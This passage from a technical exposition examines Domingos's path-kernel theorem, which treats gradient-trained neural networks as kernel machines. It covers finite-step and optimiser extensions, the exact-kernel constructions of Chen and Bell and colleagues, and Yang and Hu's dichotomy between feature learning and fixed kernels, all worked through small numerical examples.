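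If training continues until the output is 2.99, the path kernel at input 1 grows from 3.00 to 5.30 and the weight falls from 0.63 to 0.38, although the output barely changes. A large path kernel may therefore mean only that training continued long after the network had learned the example. Domingos mentions a variant that avoids this, the loss-weighted path kernel. It keeps the loss derivative inside the integral, so moments when the residual was close to zero contribute little, and it gives every example the weight $-1$.

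### How the path kernel differs from the NTK

The theorem needs no great width, as the example with two parameters shows, and the inputs can be objects of any kind.

The drawback is that the path kernel is unknown until training is over. The NTK follows from the architecture and the statistics of the starting parameters, whereas the path kernel depends on the route the parameters take during training, which in turn depends on the labels. Training the same network on the same inputs with different labels leaves the NTK unchanged but generally produces a different path kernel. Computing the path kernel requires training the network and evaluating gradients all along the way, and by then the network can already produce the prediction itself. The theorem therefore explains a prediction after the fact, while the NTK can be used to forecast one.

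When the tangent kernel does stay fixed, the two views agree. $K$ then comes out of both integrals in the fifth line, so that

$$K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i) = T K(x, x_i), \qquad a_i = -\frac{1}{T} \int_0^T r_i(t)\, dt.$$

When the kernel stays fixed during training, the weights no longer depend on the query, and training indefinitely leads to the kernel regression formula that the previous section gave for very wide networks. The path kernel thus includes lazy training as a special case. It also covers training in which the kernel changes, but the theorem does not explain how or why the kernel changes.

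### What Domingos infers

Domingos draws much larger conclusions from the theorem than its few lines of calculus might suggest. One concerns what the parameters contain. Integrating gradient flow gives

$$w(T) = w(0) - \sum_{i} \int_0^T r_i(t)\, \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x_i)\, dt,$$

so every training example leaves its own contribution in the parameters, namely its gradients, scaled by the network's error on it and summed over training. Domingos calls the weights a superposition of the training examples. In an interview with his own department at the University of Washington, the Allen School's *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, he compares this to working out $3 \times 5 + 3 \times 7 + 3 \times 9$ as $3 \times 21$. The 5, 7 and 9 are superposed in the 21, and a single multiplication does the work of three. In the same way, running a query through a network compares it with all the training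 examples at once. An ordinary kernel machine has to keep its examples and go through them one at a time, and a million images of a million pixels each would take up terabytes.

The arithmetic is exact if the 3, which stands for the query's gradient, stays constant throughout training, as it does in a linear model. In the two-parameter network, training to an output of 2.9 moves each parameter by 0.703, while the gradient at input 2 grows from $(2, 2)$ to $(3.41, 3.41)$. Multiplying the total movement by the starting gradient gives a rise of 2.81 at that input, and multiplying it by the final gradient gives 4.79, but the true rise is 3.8. The parameters do hold a sum over the examples, but the comparisons in the theorem are spread along the training path and can't be recovered from that sum and one gradient.

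Domingos also told the Allen School that gradient descent memorises the training examples and makes predictions by comparing new cases with them, a type of learning he dates to the 1950s. He thinks this helps anyone who wants to interpret networks. A common way to explain an output is to look for training examples close to the query, and the path kernel defines the space in which to measure closeness. The architecture still matters, because it builds knowledge into the kernel. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so its kernel already reflects that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image.

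He also thinks the theorem explains why networks are brittle. Their performance can drop quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, as statisticians expect of kernel estimators in spaces with many dimensions. His example in the interview is a network that labels a car as an ostrich after a minor change to the image. This explanation works only if the network's kernel falls off with distance, which the theorem does not establish. Some kernels do not fall off, such as the kernel $1 + xx'$ in the first section, which extended a straight line to any distance. The altered car is also close to the original in ordinary distance, so the path kernel would explain the error only if it placed the two images far apart. The theorem allows this but gives no reason to expect it.

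Domingos's most controversial inference is that networks trained by gradient descent do not do much representation learning. Deep learning is usually credited with discovering useful features of the data, where older methods relied on features that people had designed. Domingos replies that a network's features are the gradients of a function that its designers chose in advance, and that "all that gradient descent does" is select among them. He concludes that the field needs better algorithms for learning representations.

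The claim depends largely on what "select" means. The designers fix the formula for the gradients, but their values depend on the parameters, which training sets from the data. In the two-parameter network the gradient at an input $x > 0$ is $(bx, ax)$, and training can only stretch it. In a large network, training can change which inputs have similar gradients. One person could call this selection from a predefined space and another could call it the discovery of a representation, and both could accept every line of the proof.

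### Far apart in distance, close in gradient space

In Domingos's view, networks compare inputs by the path kernel rather than by their ordinary distance. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the model's derivatives at them are similar. He gives the example of a sine wave, whose maxima are all close in gradient space however far apart they lie.

The example is easy to check for the model $f(x) = A \sin(\omega x + \varphi)$, whose parameters are the height $A$, the frequency $\omega$ and the shift $\varphi$. Its gradient is

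$$\left( \sin(\omega x + \varphi),\; A x \cos(\omega x + \varphi),\; A \cos(\omega x + \varphi) \right).$$

At every maximum the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, so the gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the tangent kernel between any two maxima is 1, however far apart they are. At a zero crossing, a quarter of a cycle from a maximum, the sine is 0, so the kernel with every maximum is 0. A small training step that raises one maximum therefore raises them all equally and leaves the zero crossings where they are.

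This works because the model is already a sine wave with the right frequency. If training is still adjusting $\omega$, two distant inputs that end up at maxima were at different points in the wave's cycle earlier in training, and the path kernel includes those earlier stages.

There is some experimental evidence for ordinary networks. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a two-layer network on $\sin x$ and on a square wave with jumps at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. On the sine wave, inputs that were close together had similar gradients. On the square wave, inputs near a jump could be close together but have very different gradients. They also trained a classifier to tell points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disk. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes, while most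 of its 100 nearest by gradient similarity after training shared its label. Courtois and colleagues had tried a similar task with a much wider gap between circle and disk, where the two sets of neighbours were nearly the same. So gradient similarity seems to differ from distance where fitting the labels requires it. However, all of these comparisons use the tangent kernel at a single moment, not the path kernel of the theorem.

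### Finite steps and several outputs

The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely small steps, and real training takes finite ones. Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum. If step $k$ has learning rate $\eta_k$ and there are $S$ steps, then

$$f_S(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i} \sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \eta_k\, r_i(k)\, K_{w(k)}(x, x_i) + O\Big( \sum_{k} \eta_k^2 \Big).$$

The last term adds up the second-order effects that the one-step rule neglects.

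In the two-parameter network, the single step of 0.1 in the first section left a gap of 0.08 at input 2. Two steps of 0.05 cover the same training time and leave a gap of 0.039, while ten steps of 0.01 leave about 0.008. In linear regression the gap is exactly zero, because the output has no second-order part.

The bound does not guarantee a small error over a long training run. Courtois and colleagues trained one small network for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, so the sum of the squared step sizes is 1, and the constant that multiplies this sum is unknown. The true error may still be small, because the parameters move less and less as the loss falls.

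Others have tried to remove or calculate the error. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) argue that training with practical step sizes does not follow gradient flow closely, contrary to what Domingos assumes. They treat each step as a straight line through parameter space, keep the gradients of the training examples at their values from the start of the step, and average the query's gradient along the line. During the same step of 0.1 in the two-parameter network, the gradient at input 2 averages $(2.2, 2.2)$. Its dot product with the training gradient $(1, 1)$ is 4.4, so the predicted rise is $0.1 \times 2 \times 4.4 = 0.88$, which equals the actual rise. The result for a whole training run is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

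*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) keeps the integral and adds a correction proportional to the learning rate. The correction compares the same gradients but gives more weight to directions in parameter space where the loss has high curvature. For full-batch training, this reduces the remaining error from order $\eta$ to order $\eta^2$.

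Most networks also have more than one output, so Courtois and colleagues use a kernel whose value is a square matrix, $J(x) J(x')^\top$, where row $i$ of $J(x)$ is the gradient of the $i$-th output at $x$. Each entry describes how an error in one output at a training example affects one output at the query. For a classifier with ten classes, the similarity of two images therefore consists of a hundred numbers.

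### Random batches, momentum and adaptive steps

Ordinary training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Domingos handles this by multiplying each example's term by an indicator that is 1 while the example is in the current batch and 0 otherwise, but he still assumes tiny steps. In *On Interpolation Formulas*, Guo and colleagues allow a finite learning rate $\eta$. They approximate SGD by gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on how much the gradient varies between batches. The noise averages out to first order, leaving an effect of order $\eta$. The path-kernel formula therefore still holds, but for the expected output, meaning the average over many runs with different random batches. The second-order paper by Guo and colleagues also estimates how far a single run is likely to be from that average.

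They prove similar theorems for three popular refinements of SGD, including Adam, for which Courtois and colleagues had been unable to derive a formula.

| Optimiser | Change to the training step | Change to the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Uses a random batch | Averages over random training paths | Order $\eta$ |
| SGD with momentum | Adds a fading sum of earlier gradients | Compares the query's current gradient with earlier gradients of the examples | Order $\eta$ |
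| RMSprop | Divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients | Gives such parameters less weight in the dot product if their gradients have been large | Order $\eta$ |
| Adam | Does both | Makes both changes | Order $\sqrt{\eta}$ |

With momentum, an example keeps influencing the output after its batch has passed. At the common setting of 0.9, each step keeps 90% of the accumulated gradient, so a contribution retains a little over a third of its strength after ten steps. A single term of the sum now compares gradients taken at two different times, so it is no longer a symmetric similarity, and swapping the query and the example can change the score.

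RMSprop and Adam alter the similarity itself. Suppose two inputs have the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their ordinary dot product is 8, so a step that raises one output also raises the other. If the optimiser divides the first parameter's steps by 10 because its gradients have been large, and leaves the second parameter's steps unchanged, the similarity becomes $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. A step that raises one output now slightly lowers the other. The similarity by which a network extends its training can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as on the architecture and the data.

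The result for Adam is weaker because noise enters its running average of gradients and affects the parameters again in later steps. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is about 0.03. The theorems for RMSprop and Adam also assume that the running averages cover more steps as the learning rate shrinks, but in practice people tend to keep the averaging settings fixed.

All these versions require smoothness. Courtois and colleagues assume that the output has continuous second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Guo and colleagues assume that the loss and the output have continuous derivatives, with limits on how fast they grow. ReLU units violate these conditions because their derivative jumps, while smooth substitutes such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, satisfy them. For a ReLU network, the argument holds as long as no unit switches on or off for any example. But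 SGD may cross such boundaries repeatedly, and a proof would have to bound how often this happens, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work. The image classifiers in their experiments used ReLU units, so the theorems do not strictly cover them.

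## Whether the path-kernel formula describes a real kernel machine

In the path-kernel formula, both the weights $a_i$ and the term $b$ depend on the query, whereas in a kernel machine, by definition, they don't. Domingos thinks the weights still play much the same role as in a support vector machine, because an example gets a larger weight if the loss was more sensitive during training to the network's output on that example.

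A small network shows the dependence. We add a bias $c$ to the two-parameter network, so that $f(x) = a \max(0, bx) + c$, and start with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$. We train it by gradient flow on input 1 with label 3 until its output for that input reaches 2.9.

| Query | Output before training | Rise during training | Path kernel with input 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
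| 1 | 1 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.35 | 5.38 | 0.62 |

Although there is only one training example, it needs a different weight for each query. The weight is an average over training of the gap between label and output, and this gap shrinks as training proceeds. At $-1$ only the bias matters, so the tangent kernel with input 1 is always 1 and all moments of training count equally. At 1 and 2 the tangent kernel grows, so later moments, when the gap is small, count for more. If we used the weight 0.63 at $-1$ as well, the formula would give a rise of 0.39 there instead of 0.45.

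The differences can be much larger than this. Courtois and colleagues call the dependence "difficult to interpret" and note that the tangent kernel, which supplies the weighting in the average, need not be positive. Suppose the kernel between a query and an example is 1 for one unit of time, while the output at the example is 2 too low, and then $-0.9$ for another unit, while it is 0.1 too low. The weight is

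$$\frac{2 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 19.1,$$

although the output was never more than 2 away from the label.

### What fixed weights are good for

If the weights could depend on the query in any way, the formula could represent any function $f$ with any kernel that is never zero. Setting $a_i(x) = f(x) / (n K(x, x_i))$ gives $\sum_i a_i(x) K(x, x_i) = f(x)$. Domingos's weights are not arbitrary, since training determines them, but the useful theorems about kernel machines assume weights that are the same for every query. For example, the norm in the first section applies to sums $\sum_i \alpha_i K(\cdot, x_i)$ with constant $\alpha_i$, and so does the inequality that limits how much such a function can change between similar inputs.

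In *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) prove that an infinitely wide network becomes a support vector machine with the NTK if it trains on the same loss and penalty that support vector machines use. They then ask how far every pixel of an image can change before the classification might change. Within a given range of pixel values, each kernel value $K(x, x_i)$ has a lower and an upper limit. Taking the lower limit for examples with positive weights and the upper limit for those with negative weights gives a guaranteed minimum for the output, because the weights stay the same when the image changes.

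For telling handwritten zeros from ones, the guarantee covered changes of 0.0080 per pixel on average. A standard method that works directly on the network rather than the kernel gave 0.0073 at a width of 1,000 and only 0.0003 at a width of one million. The kernel calculation would not work if the weights depended on the query, because the weights could then also change within the range.

The query-dependent constant $b$ is less of a problem. It is zero for every query if the network starts with an output of zero everywhere, or if we subtract its starting output.

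Courtois and colleagues avoid the difficulty by claiming only that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. At the start of training in the small network, the gap is 2 and the tangent kernel between input 1 and the queries $-1$, 1 and 2 has values 1, 3 and 5. The outputs therefore rise at rates of 2, 6 and 10, which are the kernel values multiplied by a single weight of 2. At the end of training, the single weight is 0.1 and the kernel values are 1, 5.9 and 10.8. Because both the weight and the kernel change during training, adding up the changes gives a sum of a great many kernel machines, each with its own similarity. This sum correctly describes the trained network, but it doesn't provide a single norm that training could have kept small.

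### Moving the loss derivative into the kernel

Another way to get fixed weights is to put whatever changes during training into the kernel. Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel includes the entire loss derivative, so every example has the weight $-1$. But the loss derivative can be negative, and then an example can have a negative similarity to itself, which is impossible for a kernel.

Chen and colleagues leave the sign of the derivative in the weight and move only its size. Write $\ell_i'(t)$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at example $i$. Without a penalty, their formula for a network of any width is

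$$f_T(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int_0^T |\ell_i'(t)|\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt,$$

where $a_i$ is $+1$ if the derivative is negative and $-1$ if it is positive. The weight no longer depends on the query.

Chen and colleagues also allow a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights, with strength $\lambda$. Domingos would add the penalty's effect to $b$, which makes $b$ depend on the query in a more complicated way. Chen and colleagues instead note that the output is linear in those weights, so the penalty pulls each output toward zero at a rate proportional to that output. Solving the resulting equation multiplies the starting output by $e^{-\lambda T}$ and the contribution from time $t$ by $e^{-\lambda (T - t)}$. With long enough training, the starting function and the query-dependent constant both fade away.

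All this assumes that the loss derivative at each example keeps the same sign throughout training. It always does for the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f})$ with labels of $\pm 1$, because the derivative is $-y / (1 + e^{yf})$, which has the same sign as $-y$. The coefficient $a_i$ is therefore the example's own label, $y_i$. With the squared loss, the sign can change. For example, the discussion of wide networks used two training points 10° apart. If their labels are 1 and 0.1 and both outputs start at zero, the network quickly raises both outputs towards the average label, 0.55, because the points are so similar. The second output overshoots its label on the way, so its derivative changes sign.

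Even when the signs stay constant, $K$ is usually not a kernel. A kernel must give the same value when its two inputs are swapped, and $K$ usually does not. Suppose that for one unit of time the tangent kernel between any two of the inputs is 1, and that the loss derivative has an average size of 0.8 at example 1 and 0.2 at example 2. When example 2 is the query, the formula uses the derivative at example 1 and gives $K(x_2, x_1) = 0.8$. When example 1 is the query, it uses the derivative at example 2 and gives $K(x_1, x_2) = 0.2$.

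Bell and colleagues make this objection to the construction, but they accept that it is positive semi-definite. The same numbers contradict them. The similarities of the two examples to themselves are 0.8 and 0.2, and taking $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = -2$ in the definition gives

$$0.8 + 4 \times 0.2 - 2 \times (0.8 + 0.2) = -0.4.$$

A further problem arises when neither input is a training example, because the formula then requires a loss derivative at an input that has no label.

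Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their function is a valid kernel. In a remark after the theorem, they concede that it is symmetric only if the size of the derivative is constant. This is the case early in training under the hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines) when the output starts at zero. Their appendix nevertheless calls the function a valid kernel because it is a sum of kernels with nonnegative coefficients. That argument would work if the coefficients were the same for all pairs of inputs, but here they change from one example to the next. The problem also affects how they use the theorem, since they apply a known bound for kernel machines to bound a network's error on new data.

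### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues do obtain a kernel, for finite training steps and without assuming a very wide network. Their formula, described in the previous section, averages the query's gradient over each step but holds the training gradients fixed. This difference in how it treats queries and training examples could again break the symmetry a kernel requires.

Their solution is to attach a mark to each input that records whether it is a training example. For step $s$, the exact path kernel is

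$$K_s(x, x') = \int_0^1 \phi_{s,t}(x) \cdot \phi_{s,t}(x')\, dt.$$

If $x$ is marked, $\phi_{s,t}(x)$ is the gradient at the start of the step. Otherwise, it is the gradient at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the step. The same rule now applies to both inputs, so swapping them doesn't change the kernel's value. The kernel is also positive semi-definite because it is an integral of dot products.

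The drawback of this device is that an input's similarity to itself depends on which copies carry the mark. In the original two-parameter network, the step of 0.1 on input 1 with label 3 moves both parameters from 1 to 1.2. During that step, the similarity of input 1 to itself is 2 if both copies carry the mark, 2.2 if one does, and 2.43 if neither does. The prediction uses 2.2, which gives a rise of $0.1 \times 2 \times 2.2 = 0.44$, equal to the actual rise from 1 to 1.44. The kernel is therefore defined on marked inputs, so an image in the training set and an identical image in the test set have different features.

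Bell and colleagues accept the resulting jump and interpret it as the difference between the finite steps of training and gradient flow. The jump disappears as the steps shrink. Without the marks, the function is continuous and still reproduces the network, but it isn't symmetric.

Setting all the weights of the final layer to zero before training makes $b$ constant. A classifier with ten classes then starts by giving each class a probability of 0.1 for every query, so the constant is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. Bell's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), also gives a version that keeps the network's own starting output. This version covers most networks in practice, but it reintroduces a term that depends on the query.

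### Where the residual goes under cross-entropy

The construction so far yields one kernel machine per training step, for any differentiable loss. To merge these into a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues require the derivative of the loss at each example to be the same at every step. They argue that cross-entropy meets this condition. That seems odd, because a classifier's errors shrink as it learns.

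The explanation lies in what they count as the network's output. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. We can take the score, the probability or its logarithm as the output, and each choice gives a different derivative:

| Quantity treated as the output | Loss derivative for the correct class | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.99$ |
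|---|---|---|---|
| Score | $p - 1$ | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Probability | $-1/p$ | −2 | −1.01 |
| Log-probability | $-1$ | −1 | −1 |

Domingos treats the probability as the network's output. Bell and colleagues use the log-probability, so they count log-softmax (softmax followed by a logarithm) as the network's last layer. They state that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is not constant if log-softmax is part of the loss instead. This choice changes how the formula divides terms between the weight and the kernel, but it does not affect training or the resulting parameters.

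With two classes, we can see where the residual has gone. Let $u$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Then $\log p = -\log(1 + e^{-u})$, and its gradient is $(1 - p) \nabla_w u$. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's class at the query, the tangent kernel for the log-probability of that class is

$$(1 - p(x))\,(1 - p(x_i))\; \nabla_w u(x) \cdot \nabla_w u(x_i).$$

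The factor $1 - p(x_i)$ is the size of the residual that was previously in the weight. As $p(x_i)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example's influence shrinks just as it did before.

Chen and colleagues also put the residual in the kernel, but only the example's. In Bell and colleagues' kernel, the query contributes a matching factor, because its log-probability becomes less sensitive to the scores as the probability approaches 1. This restores the symmetry. However, each example has a weight equal to the learning rate for its own class and zero for the others, so unlike the weights in a support vector machine, these don't indicate which examples in a class matter more. Bell and colleagues observe that nearly all the information the network uses is in the kernel.

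Bell and colleagues show that this treatment does not work for the squared loss, because its derivative is the residual, which changes during training. A constant derivative is sufficient for the formula to describe a real kernel machine, but it is not necessary. For any loss, a fixed tangent kernel is also sufficient, as in a linear model or an infinitely wide network.

Bell and colleagues checked their formula numerically. They drew 1,000 points from each of three overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to tell the clusters apart. With 100 evaluations of the query's gradient along each training step, the formula reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, saved its parameters after every step, and compared the network with the formula at 1, 10 and 200 evaluations per step. With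 one evaluation per step, which amounts to the earlier discrete version of the path kernel, the formula did not match the network accurately, but with 200 it did.

The agreement confirms the arithmetic and the code. It doesn't test the theorem, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The failure with one evaluation is more informative, because it means the training steps were large enough for the difference from gradient flow to matter.

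### A kernel chosen after training

Even a construction that meets every clause of the definition may not tell us much. Take any function $f$ and let

$$K(x, x') = f(x) f(x').$$

The kernel $K(x, x') = f(x) f(x')$ is symmetric, and it is positive semi-definite because $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j f(x_i) f(x_j) = \left( \sum_i c_i f(x_i) \right)^2 \geq 0$. With a single example $x_1$ at which $f$ is not zero, a weight of $1 / f(x_1)$, and $b = 0$, the kernel machine outputs $f(x_1) f(x) / f(x_1) = f(x)$.

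Any function $f$ that isn't zero everywhere is a kernel machine with one example under the kernel $K(x, x') = f(x)f(x')$, since $f(x) = K(x, x_1) / f(x_1)$ for any $x_1$ where $f(x_1) \neq 0$. This holds even if $f$ assigns each input a random number. The norm doesn't distinguish between these functions either, because the squared norm of $f$ under this kernel is always $K(x_1, x_1) / f(x_1)^2 = 1$. A small norm is informative in kernel regression because we choose the kernel before we see the labels. If we can choose it afterwards, calling a network a kernel machine doesn't rule out any function the network might compute.

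The path kernel is also known only after training. Its derivation holds whether or not the labels are meaningful, so a network that has memorised random labels has a path kernel, as does one that predicts well. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why the second network does well on new data.

The path kernel does, however, contain information that the trivial kernel $f(x) f(x')$ lacks, because it is built from the tangent kernel, which depends on how the network produces its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. The two-parameter network computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, but the tangent kernel between input 1 and itself is 2 with the first setting and 4.25 with the second. The next small training step on that input would therefore change the output about twice as much with the second setting. Anyone can measure these gradients and test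 what they imply about further training.

Measurements have also revealed properties that the definition doesn't guarantee. On the three clusters, Bell and colleagues looked at the kernel values between all the training points and a query at the centre of each cluster, and found that the values did not follow ordinary distance. Some points near the boundaries between classes had slightly higher values than the rest of their class. They attribute this to late training, when only the examples that the network still gets wrong contribute much to the gradient. They also found confident predictions far from the data. Bell's thesis reports that, for both MNIST and the CIFAR photographs, a fairly small number of directions in parameter space account for 95% of the variation in the gradients.

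The formula also allows attribution, since it splits each prediction into a contribution from every training example. Bell gives this as his reason for studying kernel machines. The trivial kernel assigns the whole prediction to one example that we picked, while the path kernel divides it according to how each example changed the parameters during training.

This division is not entirely unique when steps are finite. Bell and colleagues point out that the straight line between two sets of parameters is only one possible path, and that changing the parameters one at a time gives the same outputs. The contributions can differ, though. In the step that moves $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 1.2, the output at input 2 rises by 0.88. Suppose that one example were responsible for the whole change in $a$ and another for the whole change in $b$. Along the straight line, each would contribute 0.44. If $a$ changed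 first and then $b$, they would contribute 0.40 and 0.48. This difference shrinks as the steps get smaller.

An example's contribution also doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the network were trained without that example. If a training set contains the same image twice with the same label, each copy is credited with half of what the network learned from the pair. But if we remove one copy and train a network with a fixed kernel until it fits the data, the prediction at every query stays the same, because the remaining copy now contributes as much as both did before.

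## The view that networks succeed by learning features

Domingos concluded from the path-kernel theorem that gradient descent does little representation learning, but the more common view is that this is mainly what it does. On this view, a network's inner units respond to nothing in particular at first, and training turns some of them into detectors for edges, wheels or parts of speech. This is compatible with the path kernel, which includes any changes during training, but not with a fixed kernel, whose features stay the same.

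The complaint that infinitely wide networks do not represent features is as old as the study of these networks. In the 1990s Radford Neal proved that a random network with one very wide hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Pleiss and Cunningham recount in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) that Neal called this result "disappointing" because the hidden units of an infinite network no longer represent hidden features.

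### Either features or a fixed kernel

Whether a network still learns features at infinite width depends on how its starting weights and learning rate change with its width. The section on wide networks compared two scalings for one hidden layer of $m$ units. The NTK scaling puts $1/\sqrt{m}$ in front of the sum over units, while the mean-field scaling puts $1/m$ in front and multiplies the learning rate by $m$.

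Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified all choices of this general kind. They took fully connected networks of any depth and let three quantities vary as powers of the width: the factor that multiplies each layer's weights, the size of the random starting weights, and the learning rate. Some combinations make the activations or outputs blow up as the width grows. Others leave the network's outputs unchanged by training. Yang and Hu set both kinds aside and proved that every remaining combination leads to exactly one of two limits:

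- The activations of the last hidden layer change during training by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. This is their definition of feature learning.
- The outputs follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

This result, called the dynamical dichotomy, depends on one exponent, $r$. After a fixed number of training steps, the activations in the last hidden layer have changed by an amount proportional to $m^{-r}$. A negative $r$ would make this change blow up as $m$ grows, so $r$ is either zero, which gives feature learning, or positive, which gives a fixed kernel.

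| Scaling | Change in an inner unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Fixed kernel |
| Ordinary code, learning rate proportional to $1/m$ | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | Constant | Feature learning |
| Maximal update | Constant | Feature learning |

The second row matters in practice. If someone widens an ordinary network and keeps the learning rate the same, the outputs eventually blow up. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to the width cures this, but it also leads to the fixed-kernel limit. Yang and Hu therefore proposed the scaling in the last row, the maximal update parametrization, which changes the relative size of the first and last layers so that every layer learns as fast as it can without a blow-up. (Ordinary networks of finite width do learn features. The theorem is about where they end up as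 the width grows.)

A network whose units stop moving unsurprisingly has a fixed kernel. The theorem adds that no scaling in the family falls between learning features and having a fixed kernel. For example, none has as its limit the NTK's equation with a second-order correction, though such a correction might improve on the NTK. The proof assumes either the tanh nonlinearity or a smoothed ReLU, and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. Some assumption about the nonlinearity is necessary, because in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, the units can move by a constant amount while the kernel stays fixed if only the lower weights train.

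### Why the inner units stand still

Training can affect an inner unit only through the unit's effect on the output, which depends on its outgoing weight. In the NTK scaling that weight is effectively about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so raising the unit's activation by 1 changes the output by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and gradient descent moves the unit in proportion. The output still changes because the many tiny contributions add up (see the section on wide networks).

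In the mean-field scaling the outgoing weight is even smaller, about $1/m$, but the learning rate is large enough that each unit moves by a constant amount. The $m$ contributions of about $1/m$ then add up to a change of order 1 in the output. The two networks can therefore change their outputs equally fast, although only the mean-field network changes its units.

What the next layer sees can be summed up by how similar two inputs look to the hidden units on average:

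$$F(x, x') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)\, h_j(x'),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$. Yang and Hu call this the feature kernel. If every $h_j$ moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, then $F$ also moves by at most about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and in the limit it doesn't move at all.

### What carries over to a second task

Engineers often train a network on one task with plenty of data and then reuse it for another with little data, which is called transfer learning. In the simplest version, they discard the final layer, freeze the rest and train a new final layer. The new layer is a linear model on top of the old activations, so its predictions depend on the earlier training only through $F$. In the NTK limit, $F$ stays the same as it was at random initialization, so the earlier training has no effect on these predictions. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in this limit is no better than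 a random start even if engineers retrain the whole network on the second task or replace the final layer with a new deep network.

A network that keeps its old final layer does retain some of what it learned on the first task. The formula for a trained wide network had two parts, kernel regression on the labels and a bracket containing what remains of the starting function $f_0$. When training on the second task starts from the network trained on the first, $f_0$ is the function learned on the first task, and the bracket contains the part of it that the new examples don't overwrite.

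A small example shows how little this can help. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the kernel is the dot product. The first task has the label $x_1 + x_2$, which the model learns perfectly. The second task has the label $-(x_1 + x_2)$ and a single training example, the input $(1, 0)$ with label $-1$. We then test the model at $(0, 1)$, where the correct output is also $-1$.

| Model for the second task | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
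|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, no earlier training | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed kernel, starting from the old function | −1 | +1 |
| Hidden unit that learned $x_1 + x_2$, new final weight | −1 | −1 |
| Correct answer | −1 | −1 |

The two inputs have similarity zero under the dot product, so the new example can't correct the old answer at $(0, 1)$, and earlier training makes the result worse. If the two tasks had been identical, the old answer would have been right and earlier training would have helped. The fixed kernel carries over its old answers, whereas the learned unit carries over the feature it learned, the sum of the coordinates.

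Some people dispute that a network in the NTK limit lacks learned features. One objection is that a feature can be a weighted combination of many units, which people who study the insides of networks often look at, and $m$ tiny changes can add up in a combination. Defenders of the result concede that this happens in some combinations. Each unit changes by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the weights also have size $1/\sqrt{m}$ and their signs match the directions in which the units moved, the combination changes by about $m \times 1/\sqrt{m} \times 1/\sqrt{m} = 1$, as much as its typical starting value. The network's output is one such combination. With randomly chosen signs, however, the changes mostly cancel and leave only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so almost all combinations barely change.

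Critics reply that nobody would choose the combinations at random. A standard tool for finding them is principal component analysis, which picks out the combinations that vary most across inputs, and these might be the ones that training has changed. But the principal components of the hidden layer depend only on the dot products between activations that make up $F$, so if $F$ doesn't change in the limit, the components don't either.

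The critics also point out that a different starting function can speed up the second round of training and can affect which of the many functions that fit the new data the network learns. Both points are correct, and the table shows the second. The defenders then weakened their claim from no transfer to the least possible transfer. On this version, the old function helps only if the features of an input are related to the output in the same way in both tasks. The two sides still disagree about how much this matters for real networks. The critics argue that if fixed kernels predict about as well as trained networks on the original task, it would be odd for transfer to depend on a mechanism that plays no part in that success. The defenders answer that kernels do about as well only on easy tasks.

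### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested their theory on two tasks that depend on learned features. One was Word2Vec, an early method of turning each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Its network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and it learns to predict a word from the words around it. The hidden layer's activations serve as the word's list. To answer "what is to queen as man is to woman?", the program subtracts the list for "woman" from the list for "man", adds the list for "queen", and finds the word whose list has the largest dot product with the result.

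They trained on text8, the first 100 million characters of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, and on fil9, a larger sample from the same source. The table gives the share of analogies answered correctly.

| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| NTK limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 hidden units | 41.6% | 54.2% |
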